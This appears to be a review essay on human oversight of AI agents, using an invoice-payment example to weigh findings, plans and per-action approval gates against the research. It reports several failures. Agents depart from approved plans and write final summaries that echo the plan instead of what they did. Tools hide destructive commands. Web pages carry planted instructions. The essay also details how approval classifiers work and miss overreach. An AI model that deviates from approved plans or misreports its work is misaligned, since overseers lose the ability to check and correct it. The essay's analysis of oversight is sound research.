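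This objection is right about what the experiment tested, but crews in real plants have to deal with broken equipment too, and so will people who use agents. Suppose the bank rejects a transfer and the invoice agent stops to ask the clerk what to do. The agent has done nothing wrong, but the clerk still has to understand the situation well enough to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is some evidence that experienced people can do that even when the machine has been doing most of the work, though it has little bearing on whether a clerk can cope when the agent has misread an invoice.

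The objection about situation awareness is also strong. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that operators can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a clerk may know that account numbers matter without knowing that one has changed. The measure probably captured something useful about the crews' understanding, but a person approving an agent's action needs to know the actual values at that moment.

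The crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. Professionals may notice a loss of control before it affects their performance, or they may just dislike an unfamiliar system, and the ratings don't show which explanation is right. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could compare gains with losses.

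Their remaining objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They had added data from two more scenarios, which made the analysis much more sensitive, and still found no significant effect of the degree of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). The added data considerably weaken the objection about sample size but don't resolve the one about the valve, because more scenarios of the same kind still test the same kind of failure.

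Wickens and colleagues also mention accident reports, which often cite low situation awareness among pilots. These reports show that experienced people in real cockpits can lose track of what their automation is doing. They cannot show that the problem grows with the degree of automation, because they leave out the flights where automation helped. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was open for real work settings, and that still seems right. The trade-off has reasonable support for people doing simplified tasks, but there is too little evidence to say whether it exists for professionals.

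### Later tests

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested recovery in a simulated air traffic control task. An aid helped participants deal with conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Sometimes the aid failed to resolve a conflict and the participant had to prevent it. As expected, people with the less automated aid did so faster. The experiment tested failures of the aid itself, as Wickens and colleagues had asked, but it again used a simplified simulation, so it does not answer Jamieson and Skraaning's objection.

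The usual explanation for the trade-off is that automation lowers situation awareness and that low awareness makes recovery worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This supports the second part of the explanation, but the study didn't test the whole or show that low awareness caused poor performance. Of the factors it examined, task type had the strongest association with awareness, which gives some support to Jamieson and Skraaning's view that results from one kind of work may not carry over to another.

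The newer evidence on workload is as uneven as the old. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings about drivers of partly automated cars as mixed. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reports reliably lower workload and moderate performance gains from adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. Sometimes handing work back might preserve some of the person's ability to recover from failures, so these results are weak evidence about an agent that always does the same share of the work.

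### Approving is not choosing

Most of the experiments give little support to the idea that an approval gate will bring people back into the loop after automation has taken them out, though people who want gates sometimes cite this research for that purpose. Most of the experiments compared people who chose an action with people whose machine chose it. A clerk who approves an agent's payments is in the second group, because the agent has already picked the payee, the amount and the account, and the clerk can only accept or refuse.

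The meta-analysts attributed the critical boundary to the generation effect. If they are right, the benefit comes from making the choice oneself. An approval gate on actions the agent has already selected falls after that boundary, so the person approving them would miss most of the benefit.

Two of the experiments that found recovery losses did include approvers. In the life-support experiment, the group that got worse at manual control had confirmed every repair before the machine carried it out. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment included both approvers and people who only watched. It compared five levels of control, from manual work to full automation, and at one intermediate level the expert system acted only with the person's consent. According to Manzey and colleagues, situation awareness fell most under full automation, not with the consent system. An approval gate may therefore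 be better for recovery than no gate, but a single experiment is weak evidence for that.

An experiment on pilots' tasks suggests that people also feel less connected to an action when a machine has prepared it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes how a French group had participants steer a simulated aircraft away from a conflict. Doing this fully by hand meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The researchers automated this procedure to four degrees and asked participants to estimate the time between the button press and the message that the manoeuvre had succeeded. People usually perceive their own actions and the effects as close together in time. The more of the procedure the machine did, the longer participants judged the interval to be, which suggests they felt less strongly that they had caused the result.

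The experiment's result is at most a hint about why approvers might check less. Pressing the button on a heading the computer has chosen is much like approving a payment, but the experiment measured a feeling about cause and effect. A clerk could feel detached from a payment and still compare the account numbers carefully.

However, a good reviewer does more than press a button. A clerk might open the invoice, look up last month's payments and decide what the company owes before reading the agent's proposal. That clerk has made a choice, even if the log records only an approval. The life-support students, who checked most of the evidence, kept their skill at diagnosis. The important thing seems to be that the reviewer reaches a conclusion independently. Most gates don't require that, and one that did would take nearly as long as doing the analysis by hand.

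A clerk who can't run the whole process alone can still stop the fraudulent payment, provided the clerk has some way to see that the account number is wrong. But judging twelve payments a week is much less likely to keep the clerk able to do the payment run when the agent is down. To preserve that ability, the meta-analysts recommended that people keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out. For the clerk, that would mean working through some invoices from start to finish, whatever gates the company puts on the rest.

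### Carrying the findings over to AI agents

In the experiments that measured recovery, people usually knew that the aid had stopped working and that they had to take over. An agent can also fail while appearing to succeed, with twelve completed payments and a tidy summary, so nobody takes over. The clerk may see nothing unusual until a supplier phones to ask for the money. Griffiths and colleagues' task is a little closer to this, since participants had to deal with conflicts that the aid had missed, but they could still see the two aircraft on the screen. The recovery experiments are therefore weak evidence about how likely people are to notice such an error. The experiments on wrong advice are a better guide, though nobody has pooled them.

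The recovery results apply more directly if the agent stops partway through a task. If it crashes after six payments, the clerk has to find out which six went through, whether a seventh is in progress, and how the agent decided on the amounts. Answering these questions takes situation awareness, and a clerk who had chosen the payments could probably do it faster than one who had approved them one by one.

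Speed matters less in an office, however. A pilot with ice on the tailplane has seconds to respond, and most of the experiments measured delays or control errors over a few minutes, but a payment run can usually wait a few days. The company might also restart the agent or give the job to a different one, in which case it hardly matters how well the clerk works by hand. But if the agent stopped because a forged invoice had misled it, the same invoice could also mislead the restarted agent or a different one. How much recovery performance matters therefore depends on how long the work can wait and on whether the restarted or different agent is likely to fail for the same reason.

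According to Macnamara (2026), the systems in early research on automation bias were also rudimentary compared with AI. They followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input, whereas AI systems adjust to new inputs and often imitate an expert's judgement. Macnamara suggests that people may therefore be especially prone to trust information from an AI over that from a person, even when the AI is less accurate. If so, the experiments underestimate how often a reviewer will accept an agent's wrong proposal.

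Reviewers at work could also have an advantage over most of the experiments' participants, because real systems tend to fail under particular conditions that a reviewer can learn. In most of the experiments, failures came at random, so participants could learn how often the machine failed but not when. A clerk might notice over several months that the agent mishandles credit notes, or that it accepts any change of bank details that arrives on headed paper, and check those cases more closely. The clerk would then review better than any participant in a two-hour session, at least until the developer replaced the model and the agent began to make different mistakes.

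## Signing off before the work starts: findings, options or a plan

Before it pays anyone, the invoice agent could stop and show the clerk its findings, a set of options or a finished plan. With findings, the clerk reads what the agent has learned and assumed, then decides what to pay. With options, the clerk picks one of several courses of action. With a plan, the clerk approves or edits a list of intended payments. The three differ in how much they leave the clerk to decide, which seemed to matter in several of the older experiments.

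### How much is left to choose

A sign-off on findings comes before the critical boundary, because the agent has gathered and analysed information but hasn't chosen an action. For each invoice, the clerk might see the supplier, the amount, the last payment to that supplier and the account number on file. The clerk would then see the duplicate bill beside last month's payment, and the fraudster's account number beside the supplier's old one. The agent should also list its assumptions, such as treating a bill as new because the invoice number differed by one digit. If the findings only listed which invoices are due, they would lose much of their advantage over a plan.

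Picking among options is on the boundary, because the agent decides which courses of action are worth considering and the clerk makes the final choice. For the invoice with the changed account number, the options might be to pay the new account, to pay the old one, or to hold the payment and phone the supplier. Comparing them takes more thought than approving one. But if the agent leaves out the phone call, the clerk may not think of it either. The order matters too, because in the simulated battle a wrong ranking misled people even when every option was on the screen. It is probably safer for the agent to list the options alphabetically, with the facts for each, and not to mark a favourite. Ordinary invoices offer no real choice, so options are worth the clerk's time only where sensible people might decide differently.

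Approving a plan, like approving single payments, falls beyond the boundary, but being able to edit the plan gives the human some of the choice back. A clerk who strikes out one of twelve payments has decided about that payment, but the agent still chose the other eleven.

Users may see little need for the earliest of these sign-offs. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked students how much they wanted to approve what OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, did on five tasks. They wanted approval far more for an email task, where the agent took a step they could not undo, than for any other task, including one where it only made a recommendation. Worrying most about irreversible steps makes sense, but a wrong finding can lead straight to one. A clerk who approves the findings without checking them because they are "only information" loses the easiest chance to catch the duplicate.

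### An experiment on editing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people add when they can edit an agent's plan, oversee its execution, or both. The 248 participants, recruited through an online platform, each worked through six everyday tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants were in four groups of 60 to 64 people, which could take part in planning, execution, both or neither. Any stage they couldn't take part in ran automatically. Those with access to planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those with access to execution saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.

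The table shows the share of participants in each group whose task ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither stage open | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency twice | Flawed | .00 | .00 | .10 | .13 |
| 2. Pay off a credit card | Flawed | .78 | .72 | .66 | .75 |
| 3. Book a TV repair | Flawed | .44 | .42 | .36 | .52 |
| 4. Set alarms | Sound | .95 | .89 | .75 | .82 |
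| 5. Book flights | Sound | .98 | .91 | .92 | .90 |
| 6. Plan a trip | Sound | .06 | .23 | .03 | .22 |
| Average | | .54 | .53 | .47 | .56 |

The averages do not differ significantly. The researchers had predicted that involvement at either stage would improve both the results and people's judgement of when to trust the agent, but the data supported none of these predictions. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one. The results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages.

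In task 1, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both exchanges under one main step. The agent could turn each main step into only one action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two solved the problem, and the groups that could edit the plan did significantly better, though only 10% to 13% of participants in those groups got a correct result. To see the flaw, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the agent turned text into actions, because the plan included everything in the request.

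Editing lowered the success rate in task 4, where the agent's plan for the alarms was already right. Fully automatic runs succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 75% when participants could edit the plan and 82% when they also oversaw execution. One heading in the plan was "Set the alarm for every day", although the details beneath it correctly specified Monday to Friday. The heading may have led some people to correct the plan needlessly.

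These two tasks give a rough idea of when editing is worthwhile. Compared with full automation, planning alone gained 10 percentage points on the flawed currency plan and lost 20 on the sound alarm plan. If $q$ is the share of plans with a flaw like the one in task 1, and the rest are like task 4, editing improves the overall success rate when

$$0.10\,q > 0.20\,(1 - q)$$

which means that more than two-thirds of the plans would have to be flawed. The estimate is only illustrative, since it uses the two most extreme tasks and treats a missed currency exchange as no worse than a wrong alarm. But it does show a problem that grows as agents improve. The better their plans become, the more often a reviewer's edits fall on plans that needed none.

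He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan with top marks from the researchers or distrusted one with lower marks. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone judged the same six plans, so the share who trusted each one can be calculated from the published scores. On average, 87% trusted the three flawed plans, the same share as for the three sound ones, so participants apparently could not tell them apart. He and colleagues think this happened because the flawed plans were plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of the request.

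This result needs careful interpretation because a plan's quality rating did not always match its success. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result in 78% of automatic runs, while the sound travel plan did so in only 6%. Anyone who trusted the credit card plan and doubted the travel plan would have predicted the outcomes fairly well, but would have been scored as miscalibrated on both.

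The travel plan failed during execution. Participants had approved a plan that included showing the user several itineraries and asking for a choice, but the agent usually chose an itinerary itself, and chose wrong. Participants who oversaw execution could overrule the agent, yet only 22% to 23% of them ended up with the right trip. Across the study, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

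Involvement also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who could edit the plans were less confident in them. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date. A 2026 model would be unlikely to leave out half of a request because two transactions shared a heading, and agents such as Codex can make as many tool calls as a step requires. No replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The findings about the participants are more likely to still apply to newer models than those about the agent, since a newer model doesn't make people better at spotting a plausible mistake. If anything, the flaws that remain in a better model's plans should be harder to see.

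### Planning together

Participants in the study by He and colleagues could not change the plan once execution had begun. In co-planning, the person and the agent work out the plan together, and some systems let them return to it later. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks about it. It then lists the steps in plain language, and the user can edit them directly or by sending a message. The agent starts only after the user accepts the plan. The designers hoped users would catch misunderstandings before the agent had spent an hour on them, and would add things the agent didn't know, such as which shop officially sells a certain laptop charger. Users who knew the plan might also need to watch the agent less closely.

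The designers tested the prototype on 162 questions from a benchmark for general assistants. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had notes on how a person had solved each question. The test doesn't isolate the effect of co-planning, because the simulated user could also help later and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. It mostly shows how much an agent can gain from a user with the right knowledge. A clerk may have little to add to a plan unless they know something the agent doesn't, such as that one supplier tends to send every bill twice.

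Twelve people also tried the prototype for an hour each, on errands such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. Seven of them edited plans before the agent started, usually to add preferences. Four thought the agent followed its plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it didn't take up their changes. Ten changed parts of a plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step, much like the currency plan. One person didn't clearly understand how the system worked and so was lenient about the plans. All of them were new to the prototype and the errands were small, so this is weak evidence about experienced reviewers. But it suggests that people use a plan mainly to tell the agent what they want, rather than to look for its mistakes.

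Software developers have more practice at this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 from the same large company. Many drafted plans with their agents to reduce later review and repairs. They broke the work into small pieces that left the agent few decisions, and one wrote the key lines of code by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the problem. They struggled most with how much detail to give. Agents misread goals and overlooked constraints when a plan had too little, but the developers couldn't always tell in advance how much would be enough.

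*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers did most of their supervision during planning. Some had the agent interview them about missing details, and some gave the same plan to several agents and used their disagreements to find weak assumptions. They also wrote down what the agent should not do. For the invoice run, a rule such as "never pay an account we haven't paid before" would take the clerk a moment to write and would cover the fraudulent invoice even if nobody noticed it in a list.

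### Questions before the start

An agent can also ask the user what they want. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74%. How much a question helps seems to depend on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) blurred or removed different parts of agents' instructions. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. Unclear constraints made agents more likely to break them, and unclear background information mostly made the work more expensive. An agent with no goal tends to get stuck where somebody will see it, but an agent that doesn't know the company's rule about new bank accounts can complete all twelve payments and break the rule without any sign of trouble. The clerk should therefore probably settle the constraints first.

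Current agents rarely ask clarifying questions, and often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave agents computer tasks and left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that only involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

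Even well-aimed questions often failed to help. On the information tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement then met it in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when the original request was used. On tasks where the agent had to act, they met it in 14 of 20 (70%). The simulated users' answers were part of the problem, since 78% added details that were not in the task and 9% contradicted it. Real users might answer better, though they also change their minds.

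In action tasks, when users said they wanted to review first, agents asked them something in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm. When users told agents to act, agents asked something in 16% of runs. The instruction made a large difference, but agents still asked nothing in about a fifth of the runs where users wanted to review. This is a good reason to build the approval gate into the harness, where the agent cannot skip it, instead of relying on the prompt.

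*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, because the answers filled their context with irrelevant or unusable information. *LHAW* (2026), which tested somewhat older models, judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and that Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. Two Magentic-UI users wanted all the questions in a single interruption. A short numbered list would allow that while keeping the questions separate.

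Instead of asking about a vague request, an agent can state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response from asking and from not noticing the problem. Stating assumptions works well with a sign-off on findings, because the clerk can check them all at once and the agent doesn't have to interrupt anyone earlier. However, an agent won't list an assumption about a gap it hasn't noticed, so an empty list doesn't mean that the request was clear.

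### Forming a view before seeing the agent's

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite this as one of several biases that weaken human oversight. To counter this bias, the clerk could mark which of the forty invoices to pay before seeing the agent's twelve, with any disagreements highlighted. But that would use up much of the time the agent saves.

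A less demanding version would ask the clerk to judge only a few invoices, such as those from new suppliers or with changed details, before seeing the agent's answer. The clerk could also write down a rough total for the week before seeing the agent's figure, and look more closely if the two differed widely, though a single duplicate could easily be too small to notice against a rough estimate. Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and did not test designs like these. A clerk who disagrees with the agent more often may also stop more payments that were in order, so less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

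### The case for approving plans and the case against

Plan approval lets the clerk make one decision instead of twelve, before any money has moved. That decision is largely about intent, which the clerk knows better than the agent. For example, the clerk can see at once that the company is in dispute with one of the suppliers on the list. A plan also lists the payments together, so two payments to the same supplier are easier to spot than in twelve separate prompts.

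A plan can also improve the agent's work. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent that had to fix reported software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair. The agent fixed more faults with this plan than with no plan, whichever of four models it ran on. But it could do worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan, which is another reason to edit plans carefully.

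In the same runs, the agents did not always follow their instructions. Depending on the model, they skipped steps, reordered them or added new ones. Some of these changes were sensible. When the researchers moved the step of reproducing the fault to after the repair, one model still did it first, where it was more useful. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates across the models and led one of them to follow the plan more closely. These were small or older models working from a general recipe, so a 2026 flagship model may well stick more closely to a specific, approved plan. Still, nothing in the harness enforced the plan.

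Even an agent that follows its plan will meet situations the plan doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues argue that no approval given in advance can cover everything, because new sub-goals come up during execution and the outside world changes. The bank may reject a transfer, or a supplier may send a corrected invoice after the plan is approved. The travel task shows that an agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan.

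Once people have approved a plan, they tend to forget that the agent may not follow it. Some developers in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the work. One looked only at the plan and the end result, and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between."

The agent's final summary may not correct that impression. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, action logs and final reports from 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report leaned towards the plan, although reports in general did not resemble the plan more than the work. A clerk who approved twelve payments might therefore be reassured by a matching summary in precisely the cases where the agent did something else.

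### Asking again when the plan changes

Each of these faults leaves traces that a company can look for.

| Fault | How it shows itself | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is too vague to check | Steps such as "pay what is due", which reviewers approve within seconds | Let the agent read the invoices first, then require a payee, account and amount for every payment |
| The text is right but the actions are wrong | Missing or repeated actions under a plan that looked complete | Show the exact action next to each step |
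| An edit makes a good plan worse | More failures among edited plans than among similar unedited ones | Show what the edit will change before the agent starts |
| The agent departs from the plan | Payments in the log that were not in the plan | Stop and ask again |
| The reviewer takes the plan for a record | Nobody opens the log, and the summary repeats the plan | Set the harness's own log beside the plan |

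He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action with each plan step, so that people can see what their edits will do. In the currency task, people would have seen only one action under a step that mentioned two exchanges, which could have alerted them to the problem.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich offer a way to measure how far an agent has departed from its plan:

$$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

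Here $P$ is the list of planned steps, $L$ is the log of what the agent did, and $\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the plan is to pay suppliers A, B, C and D, and the agent pays A, C, D and then E. Three planned steps occur in the right order, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4, or .25, all of it from the missed payment to B. The unplanned payment to E adds nothing, although it is what the clerk would most want to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich track unplanned kinds of action separately, but they sort actions into only six broad types, such as reading and writing, so a payment to the wrong supplier would still look like part of the plan. To know when to ask for approval again, a company needs to compare the payments themselves.

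Magentic-UI requires a new approval whenever it makes a new plan. During the task, the model directing the work repeatedly checks whether the current plan still fits. If it doesn't, the model drafts another and returns to the user. This handles obstacles the model detects, but if it fails to detect that the agent has drifted from the plan, it drafts no new plan for the user to approve. The approach can also produce many prompts. On one set of web puzzles, the system replanned in 52.9% of tasks when it ran without a user. Three of the twelve people who tried it found it excessive to approve a new plan right after requesting the change themselves.

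It would be more reliable for the harness to decide when the clerk must approve again, using a rule about which changes are material. For the invoice run, a new payee, a different account number or a higher amount should require new approval, as should any kind of action the plan didn't mention, such as emailing a supplier. The agent should be able to read more records or pay in a different order without asking again. The harness can compare every payment request with the approved list, let exact matches through and stop everything else. When it stops a request, it should show the clerk only what has changed and why. If the clerk asked for the change, the same comparison would show whether the agent altered anything else.

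A rule like this makes the agent keep to what the clerk approved, including the clerk's mistakes. If the approved plan contained the fraudster's account number, the payment would match the plan and go through.

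## Approving single actions as they come up

When a payment differs from the approved plan, the clerk gets a prompt about that payment alone. If the company doesn't use plan approval, the clerk gets a prompt for each of the twelve payments. Because most products require approval for single actions, there is more evidence about this gate than about any other, including an experiment with over a thousand people. Most of the evidence is discouraging. People get too many prompts, and the prompts often leave out information people need to decide.

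### What an action prompt leaves out

A typical prompt shows the tool call and asks for a yes or a no. If the call is a bank transfer, the person approving it can at least read the payee, the account number and the amount. A shell command may reveal much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. It describes a prompt for "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components, the build can read the user's private login key and change the user's settings, but the prompt looks the same as it would for a safe build.

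The same command can also do different things in different folders. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which is meant to delete old build files and compile the program again. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes, so a person who reads only the command can't tell what it will delete. In one folder it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the source code and its entire history.

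To find out what a command does, the Caper system saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records what the command changed and tried to send. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. In 102 test tasks, researchers hid destructive code inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The code did damage in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

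A model did the approving, so this experiment shows what information the decision needs but not how well people would use it. The method is also limited for the clerk, because restoring a snapshot doesn't bring back money that has left the bank. Before a payment, the harness would have to work out the effects by checking whether the supplier has used this account before and whether the company has recently paid the same amount.

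### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for actions at 93%. The two figures may cover different users, models and commands, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful. Anthropic attributes the high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This resembles the complacency that psychologists found in the laboratory, except that here a prompt interrupts people each time they need to check something.

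The 97% covers only the prompts that users had left in place. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to take much more care with action prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were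 more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This association held after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The percentages are rough because the participants were volunteers reporting on their own behavior, but the results give little reason to hope that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, which show old and new code line by line, less often approved destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, or changes to live systems without checking them first. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs made them more careful or whether they inspected diffs because they were already careful.

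### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

Anthropic's figures seem to suggest that people review plans much better than actions, since they reject 39% of one and 3% of the other. But a rejection rate depends on how many proposals are bad as well as on how well people review them:

$$r = b\,d + (1 - b)\,f$$

Here $r$ is the share of all proposals that people reject, $b$ is the share that are bad, $d$ is the detection rate, and $f$ is the share of good proposals that people reject by mistake.

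When harmful commands are rare, the approval rate is almost useless for judging whether reviewers catch them. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who rejects every harmful command and 2.9% of the harmless ones will approve 97% of all commands, and so will a reviewer who rejects no harmful commands and 3% of the harmless ones.

Plans may be wrong, or not to the user's taste, more often than commands. A plan makes dozens of choices that a user might want changed, while most commands only list files or run tests. Rejecting a plan is also easy. In Claude Code the button is labeled "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change, so many of the 39% may be requests for a revision. The figure is some evidence that people read plans and respond to them, but not that they find the mistakes. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans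 as often as sound ones. To measure how often people catch mistakes, researchers have to show them proposals that the researchers know are bad.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command when it appeared in a permission prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

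The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows from those counts.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone would have stopped, and it would have required a prompt for every command.

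Human approval would have helped least with the commands that the classifier missed. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, or six of 116. If their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16. The missed commands may have looked harmless to people too. But six is a small number, and if the experiment used only a few different commands, one or two of them could account for the pattern.

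Testers' detection rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the life-support experiments, there was no such decline between five and 20 correct diagnoses, but 50 prompts is a longer run, and clicking through them takes much less thought than diagnosing a fault. Part of the fall may also reflect a change in who was answering, since fast clickers may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

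*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found signs of the same trend outside experiments, among people reviewing code changes written by agents. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests they were checking less and hadn't just learned that the agents were good.

### How much the experiment proves

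The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone working on a real company's database might look harder. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Each saw only one planted command, so nobody could learn from an earlier mistake. In the second life-support experiment, participants who had already seen the aid fail were much better at catching its next error, and a user who has lost files to an agent may be similarly alert. Most users, however, probably see dangerous commands far less often than once per session, and rarer dangers should be easier to miss.

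Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if users accept fewer interruptions. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands each reviewer would have stopped. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real tool calls, a rate too low for indiscriminate blocking to explain its lead. The 13.6% figure probably won't hold exactly elsewhere, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these flaws are unlikely to account for all of it.

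People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, while 94.1% of the actions the task required still went ahead.

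The figure is probably higher because there were only 18 prompts, each described its action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Most participants (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some participants may have wanted actions like the phone call, so 59.6% isn't purely a measure of missed errors.

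Another group in the same study wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. The reason is unclear. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or the groups may have differed from the start, because Yan recruited part of the second group separately. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the prompt arrives, and the person may then decide worse.

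### What replaced the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, most file reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which allows or blocks them. When Anthropic first described the design, the classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. The agent therefore couldn't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and instructions hidden in a web page didn't reach it directly. A quick first pass erred towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecked whatever the first had flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

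In the earlier post, the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review those changes themselves.

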